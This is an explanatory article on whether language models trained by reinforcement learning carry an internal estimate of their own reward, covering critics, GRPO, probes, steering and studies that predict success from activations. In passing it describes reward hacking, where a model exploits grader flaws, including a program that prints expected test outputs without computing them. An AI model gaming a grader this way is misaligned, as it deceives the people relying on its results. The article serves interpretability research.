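# Do reinforcement-tuned language models predict their own reward? Evidence from probing

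## Rewards, critics and probes explained

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before it produces the first token, it has already processed the question and computed many internal numbers, called activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on these activations. They found that, at least for factual questions, it could predict whether the answer would be correct, even though nobody had trained the language models to make that prediction.

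Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. A component that predicts reward has long been called a critic, and many classical methods train one on purpose. The most popular methods for training today's reasoning models leave it out, largely because it takes a lot of compute. This raises the questions of whether these models end up with something like a critic anyway, whether reinforcement learning created it, and whether their behavior depends on it.

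### Three kinds of training

Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective but uses a smaller set of chosen example answers, which the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning and several reinforcement learning methods as one update rule with different settings for where the answers come from, what scores them, and how much weight each answer gets in the update. The weight is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative for a bad answer, which makes that answer less likely.

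For mathematics and code, the grader can be a fixed rule that returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best-known example in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was trained without supervised fine-tuning, using rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. Its developers avoided neural networks as graders to prevent reward hacking, where a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the grader. The main R1 model was trained in more stages, with reinforcement learning on reasoning, then more supervised fine-tuning, then another round of reinforcement learning that also used a learned model of people's preferences.

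This makes attribution hard, since a signal in R1's activations could come from any of those stages. Some well-known reasoning models learned to reason at length without any reinforcement learning of their own. The R1-Distill models, for example, learned it through supervised fine-tuning on text that R1 had generated. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used these models for most of its experiments.

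### Value, baseline, advantage and prediction error

In reinforcement learning terms the language model is a policy, written π: given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The text so far is the state, s, and the next token is the action, a. The value of a state is the reward the policy can expect on average from there:

V(s_t) = E[ r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + … | s_t ]

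Here E is the average over all the ways the policy might continue, r is the reward at each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners training language models this way normally set γ to 1, so later rewards are not discounted.

Now suppose the only reward is a final R, equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, spell out what happens to the definition:

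V(s_t) = E[ R | s_t ] = 1 × P(success | s_t) + 0 × P(failure | s_t) = P(success | s_t)

Value is then the probability of success. An experiment that tests whether activations predict a correct answer therefore also tests whether they predict value, provided the grader judges answers correctly. Value also depends on the policy, so the same question might have a value of 0.25 for one model and 0.9 for another, or for the same model later in training.

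The simplest way to learn from reward is to sample an answer y to a question x and change the model's weights in proportion to R × ∇log π(y|x). The second factor is the direction of change that makes y more likely. With 0-or-1 rewards this works, but noisily: wrong answers contribute nothing, and a right answer to a trivial question gets the same multiplier as a right answer to a very hard one. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x), the reward one would have expected anyway, and to use the difference, called the advantage:

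A(x, y) = R(x, y) − b(x)

Subtracting a baseline b(x) from every reward leaves the average training update unchanged. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. The baseline's contribution, averaged over the answers the policy might produce, is b(x) times the gradient of the sum of all answers' probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The proof requires b(x) to be independent of the particular answer it is applied to; if the baseline depends on that answer, it can push the training in the wrong direction. A good baseline reduces the noise in the updates, and the value V(x) is a near-optimal choice for this.

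The same idea works token by token. The advantage of a token is the value after choosing it minus the value before. Adding a token to a text always gives the same new text, so, as Lambert shows, with exact values this equals the prediction error:

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The prediction error is called the temporal-difference error in full. For example, suppose a model starts a problem with a 0.25 chance of success. It finds the key substitution and the chance rises to 0.70, an error of +0.45. An arithmetic slip then lowers the chance to 0.10, an error of −0.60. The final answer is wrong, so the reward is 0 and the last error is −0.10. The three errors add up to −0.25, which is the reward minus the starting value. This total is the advantage of the whole answer, and the prediction errors divide it among the steps, with the largest negative share assigned to the slip.

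### Training with a critic and without one

A critic is a component that estimates value and whose estimates are used to train the policy. An accurate forecast of value in a model's activations is not necessarily a critic, because training may not use it.

The standard method with a critic is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed at OpenAI. Applied to a language model, one round goes as follows. The policy writes answers and the grader scores them. The critic estimates a value at every token, and the algorithm combines the current and later prediction errors into an advantage for each token. The policy then updates on those advantages, while the critic trains on the squared error (V(s_t) − V_target)², where the target comes from the rewards that actually arrived. To keep one batch from changing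 the policy too much, PPO maximizes

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where ρ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With ε at 0.2, the training gains nothing by pushing a good token's probability up by more than a fifth in one round.

For language models, the critic is usually a second network about as large as the policy, so it needs substantial extra memory and computation, as *DeepSeekMath* points out. It is also hard to train because it has to be accurate at every token, while the reward normally arrives only at the last one.

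Even a purpose-built critic can be rather weak. Gao and colleagues trained one with PPO on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. It ranked 57% of 195 pairs of alternative actions correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correct order was estimated from only three trial continuations per action, so some of the disagreement is noise. On the quarter of pairs where the critic's two estimates differed most, its accuracy was 71%. The critic still improved the agent's play. When the agent tried out four candidate actions and took the one whose result the critic valued highest, it completed 70.4% of the games, against 56.9% when it went with the majority among the four. These results are a reason not to demand too much of a critic that wasn't deliberately built.

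Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the critic. The policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. Suppose it writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and across the group these cancel. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards:

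√(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433

which gives about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The division gives rare outcomes more weight. A lone correct answer among eight gets +2.65, while a correct answer among seven correct ones gets only +0.38.

The group average is a crude estimate of value. If the true chance of success is 0.25, an average over eight answers is typically off by about 0.15. All eight answers fail about one time in ten. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward. The same happens when all eight succeed.

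GRPO's standard form also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a failed solution has nine correct steps and one mistake, training penalizes all ten steps equally. According to *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), the main difference from PPO is that a group baseline can't adapt to particular states or assign credit within an attempt. Choi and colleagues replace the group average with a baseline that they read from the policy's own activations.

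GRPO's baseline matters to the question of hidden critics because the training program computes it outside the network, by averaging rewards. No part of the objective trains the network to predict its reward, so if the activations predict it, the ability either came from earlier training or emerged as a by-product of GRPO.

Much of this vocabulary has moved back and forth between machine learning and neuroscience. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace it to psychological experiments suggesting that prediction errors drive learning, which helped inspire temporal-difference algorithms. Neuroscientists then found that the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain was strikingly similar to the errors in those algorithms. The resulting hypothesis is among the most influential in neuroscience, though Dudhabhate and Costa note that it has its controversies.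 In the actor-critic account of the brain, one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, estimates value and another selects actions. The same prediction error trains both, as the equations in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* show. Researchers still disagree about which part is the critic. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* describes one proposal that it is a set of small compartments called striosomes and another that it is the ventral striatum. In the actor-critic model in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, the error is 1 − V on rewarded trials and 0 − V on unrewarded ones, so a V of 0.25 again gives +0.75 and −0.25. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, borrow these names by analogy when they describe "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in a language model.

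### Reading activations with probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, called the activation h (many papers call it the hidden state). A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from h while the language model stays fixed. To get the training data, they run the language model on many questions, store the activations, and label each one by whether the answer was right.

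The simplest common type is the linear probe, which multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds everything up, and squashes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b)

One such probe might return 0.8 for "What is the capital of France?" and 0.3 for a question about an obscure medalist. A two-layer probe inserts an intermediate step that can capture combinations of features:

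p = σ( ReLU(h·W₁ + b₁)·W₂ + b₂ )

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Zhang and colleagues searched over probes of this form and found that in many cases the best compact choice had no intermediate layer at all, which makes it linear.

Simple probes are preferable because a flexible probe can learn the task itself rather than read the answer from the model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a test for this in which researchers give the probe randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorize. Linear probes tend to do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, which is the desired result, while more complex probes often do well on both. Belinkov also warns more broadly that a successful probe, even a linear one, shows that information is present in the activations but not whether the model uses it.

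There is an even simpler recipe, which needs no iterative training. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues average the activations for questions the model got right, average those for questions it got wrong, and subtract:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

The result is a difference-of-means direction, w. A new question's score is how far its activation lies along w from the midpoint of the two averages, so a question with an activation near the "right" average gets a high score.

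Researchers mostly judge a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.4 and three failures score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the success scores higher in five of the six success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off.

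That also means AUROC doesn't measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of being right. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins, compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. If a probe gives 0.8 to a hundred answers and 65 are right, that bin has a gap of 0.15.

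A probe can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A probe that returns the overall success rate for every question is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues took a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on the harder AIME competition problems, where its AUROC was still 0.76 but its calibration error rose to 0.28. Such a probe could still help pick the best of several attempts, but it would do worse as a baseline, because a baseline has to be on the same scale as the reward.

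### Changing activations by steering and ablation

To find out whether the model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to interfere with the activations and watch what happens. In steering, they add a chosen direction while the model runs:

h ← h + α·v

where v is the direction scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength and the sign. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, did this in Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a difference-of-means direction that they had built to track whether an attempt is going well. Pushing toward high value made the model less likely to backtrack on competition mathematics and more likely to call its answer correct, and pushing toward low value had the opposite effects. Steering establishes that a direction can change behavior when someone pushes on it. How much work the direction does when nobody touches it is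 a separate matter.

Ablation instead removes something, usually by setting it to zero. In one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues zeroed the 1% of activation vector coordinates (which they call "neurons") that mattered most to their value probe. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to 37.0%. When they zeroed a random 1% instead, accuracy was 77.0%. They caution that the coordinates they chose may overlap with ones that carry unusually large numbers, and zeroing those could disrupt the model's computation even if they have nothing to do with reward.

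## What would make an internal prediction a critic

Probing can show that a model's activations predict success, and steering can show that shifting the activations along a direction changes behavior, but neither result alone establishes that the prediction is a critic. The activations might predict success only because they encode the question's length, or how hard people tend to find questions of that kind. A critic has several properties, and a signal can have some without the others, so it helps to test for each separately.

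### Six tests

1. It forecasts reward before the outcome. A signal passes if a probe on it ranks successes above failures on new questions before the grader has scored anything. It fails if the AUROC stays near 0.5. Earlier forecasts are more impressive, because a probe that works only once the model has written its final answer may just be checking that answer.

2. It depends on the policy. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so a probe can do well by tracking general difficulty. The informative questions are the ones where models differ. Suppose model A solves a geometry problem 80% of the time and a trivia question 20% of the time, and model B does the reverse. To pass, the estimate in A's activations should be higher for the geometry problem and the estimate in B's should be higher for the trivia question. If both models' estimates favor the same question,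 the signal is difficulty.

3. It follows the reward actually given. Some graders make mistakes. A test suite might accept a program that prints the expected outputs without computing them. In a model with enough training against that grader, a value estimate should be high for such a program. If it's low, the signal tracks correctness, which is a different quantity even though the two agree on most questions. With a grader that never errs, no experiment can tell them apart.

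4. Successive estimates are consistent over time. The Bellman equation requires the value now to equal the expected reward at this step plus the (discounted) value expected at the next one:

   V(s_t) = E[ r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) | s_t ]

With no discounting (γ = 1) and a reward only at the end, a critic's current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of its possible next estimates. Suppose the current estimate is 0.50, and the next token leads to a state valued at 0.7 with probability 0.6 and to one valued at 0.2 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50, so the estimate meets the condition. If the two states were valued at 0.8 and 0.6 instead, the average would be 0.72, and the estimate of 0.50 would be too low. The estimate can change sharply from one token to the next as long as the possible changes average to zero, so a signal that drifts upward through every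 answer, right or wrong, does not meet the condition.

5. The model uses it in choosing what to do. If someone lowers the estimate in the middle of a solution, the model should act as though the attempt were going badly, for example by backtracking. The signal fails if nothing changes, or if an equally large push in a random direction has the same effect.

6. Training uses it in learning. The estimates have to help determine how the weights change, so that replacing them with other numbers during training would teach the policy something different. A signal fails if the updates would come out the same without it.

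Consistency over time can also guide the search for a value estimate. Researchers have proposed trying this on ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, starting with small gridworlds and working up to video games such as Breakout. They would record an agent's activations as it plays and fit a linear probe that minimizes the squared prediction error between neighboring steps. When almost every reward is zero, however, a probe that returns the same number everywhere has almost no error. They would therefore add a term that favors variation in the probe's outputs and another that keeps them close to the rewards that followed. A third term, which needs no reward labels, requires the agent's estimated value to exceed that of deliberately noisier versions of the same agent.

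A probe fitted to the Bellman equation may give consistent estimates because of the fitting. A cleaner test is to train the probe only on final outcomes, then check whether its estimates are consistent from step to step.

### Choosing and learning are different jobs

In the standard sense, a critic is a component whose value estimates train the policy, so it is defined by its use in learning. It doesn't need to help the policy choose what to write. In PPO, the critic's estimates are used only after the policy has written its answers, and developers can delete the critic at the end of training without changing what the policy writes. A critic doesn't need to be accurate either. The ALFWorld critic ranked only 57% of action pairs correctly, but it was still a critic.

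A signal that affects a model's choices but never enters its weight updates is an evaluator that acts only when the model runs. Such a signal could make a model abandon a bad line of reasoning, even if a developer trained that model with GRPO from start to finish and never used the signal as a baseline. Gao and colleagues' agent used its critic's values at run time to choose among candidate actions. If those values had played no part in training, it would have been wrong to call their source a critic, however useful they were.

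To pass the sixth test, an estimate must help set the advantage. Affecting learning in a looser sense isn't enough, because training sends gradients back through every activation. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1. With a critic, an estimate of 0.25 gives an advantage of +0.75, and an estimate of 0.9 gives only +0.1. With GRPO, the baseline is the group's average reward, so the advantage is the same for both estimates. POISE, the method of Choi and colleagues, passes because it computes its baseline from the activations. Adapting to feedback within a single conversation changes no weights, so it counts as choosing rather than learning.

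The first four tests cover what the signal estimates and how well, and the last two cover what the estimate is used for. Calling something a "value neuron" or "dopamine neuron" doesn't show either of these things.

### Why a good policy should contain information about value

There is a mathematical reason to expect something like value inside any good policy, whether or not anybody trained a critic. Consider a policy that maximizes its expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The size of the bonus depends on a temperature, τ. The best policy for this objective satisfies

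log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

Q(s,a) is the action value, meaning the total the policy can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. V(s) is a "soft" value that includes the bonus:

V(s) = τ·log Σ_a exp( Q(s,a)/τ )

So τ·log π(a|s) equals the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). A network that outputs the right probabilities must have computed something equivalent to the advantages of its actions, and it seems easy to infer from this that it must also have computed value.

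That step fails. Take two states at τ = 1 with two available actions each:

| | Action values | Soft value V | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Second state | 0.5 and 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.60 and 0.40 |

In the first state, the better action has probability e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.5) = 2.46 / 4.11, or about 0.60. In the second, it has probability e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0.1) = 1.65 / 2.75, also about 0.60. The action values and V are all 0.4 lower in the second state, so subtracting V from the action values removes the difference. We can recover the gap between the two actions from the probabilities, since log 0.60 − log 0.40 is about 0.4, but we can't tell whether the state is good. Recovering the gap also requires knowing the temperature, because action values 0.04 apart give the same probabilities at τ = 0.1.

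The same thing happens with whole answers. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the equations for the individual tokens add up to

τ·log π(answer | question) = R(answer) − V(question)

A soft-optimal policy therefore determines how the answers to one question compare with each other, but not how promising the question is, which is what a probe on the activations before the first word of the answer is meant to detect. GRPO doesn't provide that information either, because adding 0.4 to the reward of every answer in a group would raise the group average by 0.4 and leave every advantage unchanged.

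The limit is weaker when one option has a known value. Suppose the model can give up and receive 0, and continuing is worth 0.9 in one state and 0.5 in another. At τ = 1, the model should continue with probability 0.71 in the first state and 0.62 in the second, so the right choice depends on the absolute level of the value. A model that can abstain or start over therefore has more use for a real value estimate than one that only picks the next step of a solution.

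### Reward models in the logits

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp( f(s,a)/α ) / Σ_a′ exp( f(s,a′)/α )

This has the same form as the soft-optimal policy, with the logits f in place of the action values and α in place of τ. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this resemblance in *Generalist Reward Models* to claim that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a latent reward model.

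Their argument goes through inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from examples of expert behavior and infers a reward that would make that behavior optimal. One version of it looks for the function Q that makes this quantity as large as possible across the examples:

Q(s,a) − α·log Σ_a′ exp( Q(s,a′)/α )

Divided by α, this is the log-probability of the expert's action under a softmax policy. Maximizing it is therefore the same as next-token prediction, and the logits of a trained model are a solution. Li and colleagues then work backward from the logits to a reward for each token:

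r(s_t, a_t) = α·log π(a_t|s_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})

Over a complete answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving α·log π(answer | question) + V(question). Among answers to the same question, the most probable one gets the highest reward.

Using a reward extracted from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with no further training, Li and colleagues picked the better of two responses 70.2% of the time on the RM-Bench benchmark. The best of four purpose-trained reward models scored 70.1%. On the benchmark's mathematics questions, the extracted reward's accuracy was 56.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also used the extracted reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average score across five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%.

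Still, this is the reward that would make the training text look like expert behavior, not the one that matters for a critic. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the assumption that the training data consists of near-optimal demonstrations, which is a lot to assume about internet text. The derivation doesn't refer to the grader that later scores the model's answers, so there is no reason to expect this reward to pass the third test.

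The value term has the same problem as in the two-state example. *LC-ERD* (2026) describes the logits as inherently soft action values, but adding 5 to every logit in a state changes no probability, so next-token prediction doesn't determine their overall level. Li and colleagues concede that many rewards lead to the same expert policy, so even complete knowledge of that policy wouldn't reveal the true reward. Their guarantee covers only comparisons between two responses to the same prompt.

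Rewards of this type also generalize poorly to new wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of turning a language model into a reward model. The implicit reward of an answer y to a prompt x is

β·ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π_ref is the model before this training and β is a constant. An explicit reward model instead multiplies the activation at the end of the answer by learned weights, much as a linear probe does. In one experiment they trained both kinds, from the same starting models and on the same data, to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. Both were perfect on the wordings used in training. On paraphrases the explicit models were still perfect, and the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

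That is much worse than guessing. Raising the probability of one set of words can lower the probability of other words that mean the same thing, which lowers their implicit reward. When the subject changed instead, from general chat to mathematics or code, the implicit models did about as well as the explicit ones or better.

A model's log-probabilities can judge answers that the model can't produce. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The models were 99.3% accurate on new graphs but couldn't generate a single correct cycle.

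These models were all trained on preferences, so the paraphrase result doesn't directly test the untrained reward that Li and colleagues extract. It does suggest that if an estimate must stay stable under rewording, it is more likely to be found in the activations than in the output probabilities.

### A signal can be decodable and unused

Reading activations has its own pitfalls. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) applied the random-label test to probes trained to predict which of 45 parts of speech a word was from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared.

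A linear probe and a probe with one intermediate layer scored about the same on the real labels, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the other scored 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

Random labels for words are a natural control when the property belongs to words. Belinkov notes that the right control is less clear for whole sentences, and it is also less clear for value. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers one solution. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions in the chain succeeded more often than patches from late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore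 shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position. On average, the real probes beat the control probes by 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected something besides position.

The experiments in Belinkov's review give mixed evidence on whether models use what probes can decode. Ravichander and colleagues built training data in which a property was the same in every example, so it couldn't help with the task, and found that a probe could still learn to predict the property from the resulting model. Elazar and colleagues deleted properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations and found that some that probes could decode very well mattered little to the model's predictions. On the other hand, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better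 at matching verbs to their subjects.

When a model works on a problem, its activations reflect the topic, the length, and how familiar the wording is, all of which correlate with success. A probe for value can combine these into a good forecast even if no part of the network does, in which case the forecast exists only in the probe.

### Standards for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

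Misrepresentation is the least obvious criterion. Harding includes it because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. If an activation misrepresents an input, later layers process that input as though it had a property it lacks. So when a value estimate is too high on an attempt that is going wrong, the model should continue as if the attempt were going well, for instance by skipping a check it would otherwise make. If errors in the estimate aren't matched by errors in behavior, the model probably isn't using that estimate to decide what to do.

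*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task. The second objection has little force for critics, because the value a critic estimates is defined only relative to a particular reward.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for when an internal signal counts as something like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Each is a matter of degree. They show why accuracy isn't enough with probes that earlier researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did impressively well, but the statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France," accuracy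 on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, because the probes had been detecting something that coincided with truth in the original data.

Coherence has the same weakness, since a signal for "most Westerners believe this" could be as logically consistent as a signal for truth. Similarly, estimates of how well another model would do on a problem could satisfy the Bellman equation for that model's policy but be wrong about this model. Consistency over time therefore can't replace the test of policy dependence.

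These standards cover only some of what a critic needs. Accuracy and Harding's information correspond to the forecasting test, and use corresponds to use in choosing. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence concerns beliefs held at one moment, and they deliberately leave open what consistency over time should require. That requirement is easier to state for value, because the Bellman equation defines exactly how earlier and later estimates should be related. Use in learning has no counterpart among the standards, presumably because something can be a belief without training anything. Uniformity isn't among the six tests, because a good critic for mathematics can be useless for code. It matters more to researchers, who would like a probe trained on one subject to work on the next.

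### Changing the context to separate evaluation from description

A signal that correlates with good outcomes may only describe the input. One can test this by keeping the input fixed and changing how good it is. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* does this for preferences in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A preference differs from a forecast of reward, since a model might choose a mathematics problem and then fail it, but the same design can be used to test for a critic. One would keep the question fixed and change either the model's chances of solving it or what the grader accepts.

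The researchers repeatedly showed the model two tasks and let it choose which to complete. They used the choices to compute a score for each of 10,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict each task's score from the model's activations on that task alone. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.86. The probe could have achieved this by recognizing topics the model likes, such as mathematics, so the researchers also tested it on topics held out of its training. The correlation was still 0.82, against 0.35 for a baseline that used only a general-purpose numerical summary of the task's text. A probe on the pretrained version of Gemma reached 0.63.

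Then they changed the preferences with instructions such as "You hate cheese" and tested the original probe without retraining it. With instructions about subjects like cheese, cats and gardening, the model's new scores barely correlated with its old ones (0.11), yet the probe predicted the new scores with a correlation of 0.63. In a harder version, the instructions set a subject against a type of task. For example, they might tell the model to love cheese and hate mathematics, or the reverse, and then give it a mathematics problem about cheese. On the tasks that these instructions targeted, changes in the probe's output still correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. A probe that only detected the topic of cheese would have given about the same output under both instructions.

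Having the model play a character was a tougher test of the probe. It did well when the model played a practical Midwesterner (0.74) or an obsessive aesthete (0.73), less well for a villain (0.38), and failed for a sadist who preferred harmful requests (−0.16). But a probe trained on the villain's choices predicted the sadist's (0.68). So the original direction seems to mix evaluation with a description of what the model normally likes, and only an extreme change of context exposed the descriptive part.

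Even a direction that followed every change might only represent the character's tastes without affecting its choices. To test this, the researchers added the direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, using pairs where the model didn't always make the same choice. This shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17%, while random directions had no detectable effect on average. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction to choose, but the effect was modest, the choices were already close, and the researchers call the causal evidence weak.

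## Predicting success before the first word of an answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained language models to estimate whether they knew the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, counted how many were right, and trained an extra output to predict that fraction from the question alone. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". In reinforcement learning terms, it estimates the question's value. With a model of 52 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it was 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on Python problems and 0.62 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and calibration on new kinds of task was often poor. Putting a Wikipedia article that contained the answer before the question "What state's rodeo hall of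 fame was established in 2013?" raised P(IK) from 18% to 78%. These models had only been pretrained, without reinforcement learning. Because Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole network along with the new output, their result shows that a model can learn to forecast its own success, but not that the forecast was present before this training.

### A direction learned from trivia

Researchers looking for a forecast that a model already contains have to leave the model fixed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did this with six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a difference-of-means direction from activations at the last token of each question, using TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions. They then applied that direction, without refitting it, to questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and simple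 sums, and to GSM8K.

They compared it with two alternatives. One was to ask the model how confident it was, from 0 to 100%. The other was a "black-box" predictor, trained on the same trivia results but given only a numerical summary of each question's text from a separate OpenAI model. It could learn which kinds of question a model tends to miss, but it had no access to the model's activations. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

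| Test questions | Direction from trivia | Black-box predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the black-box predictor did slightly better than the direction for five of the six models, so the text of a question is enough for a good forecast. But the predictor did much worse on other subjects. On birth years, cities, sums and medals, the direction beat both alternatives in 22 of 24 comparisons. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, where stated confidence scored 0.91 and the direction 0.84. A probe that had only learned which trivia topics are hard would probably have transferred as badly as the black-box predictor.

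The direction failed on the word problems in GSM8K, where its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60. The presence of numbers alone can't explain this, since the direction did well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?" The activations do contain some information about success on word problems, but it seems to lie along a different direction. A classifier using a direction trained on GSM8K itself was 65% to 67% accurate, compared with 50% for the one trained on trivia. The experiment provides little evidence about models that reason at length, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used no special prompting for reasoning and the models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems.

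Directions learned from the narrower datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that some captured cues specific to one dataset. The trivia direction transferred best, probably because trivia covers many subjects.

Some models occasionally wrote "I don't know" even when the prompt pressed them for an answer. The questions that led to this scored lowest, below the ones the model answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction could be read as confidence. It could also be read as familiarity, since a measure of how famous a person is would produce much the same pattern in Mistral 7B's answers about birth years. Its highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring mistakes was to give 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882.

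These results did not depend on reinforcement learning for the tasks tested. Llama 3.1 8B was a pretrained model, four others were general instruction-tuned models, and the last was an R1-Distill model, which learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained model's AUROC on trivia was 0.80, higher than that of four of the other five models.

### Human difficulty and the model's own success rate

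To separate problems that are hard for people from problems that are hard for a model, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used mathematics problems from the AMC, a competition for secondary-school students. These problems come with difficulty scores estimated from students' results. The researchers also sampled up to 50 answers per problem from each model and recorded the fraction that were right, which is a direct estimate of value. They then trained one linear probe to predict the human difficulty score and another to predict the model's success rate, both from activations before the answer.

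The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Predictors that used only the frequencies of words in the problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for success rate. Human difficulty is therefore easier to predict from the activations, and much of it can be predicted from the wording. Part of the difference may come from noise in the measured success rates. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the rate was based on only five answers per problem, so it could take only six values.

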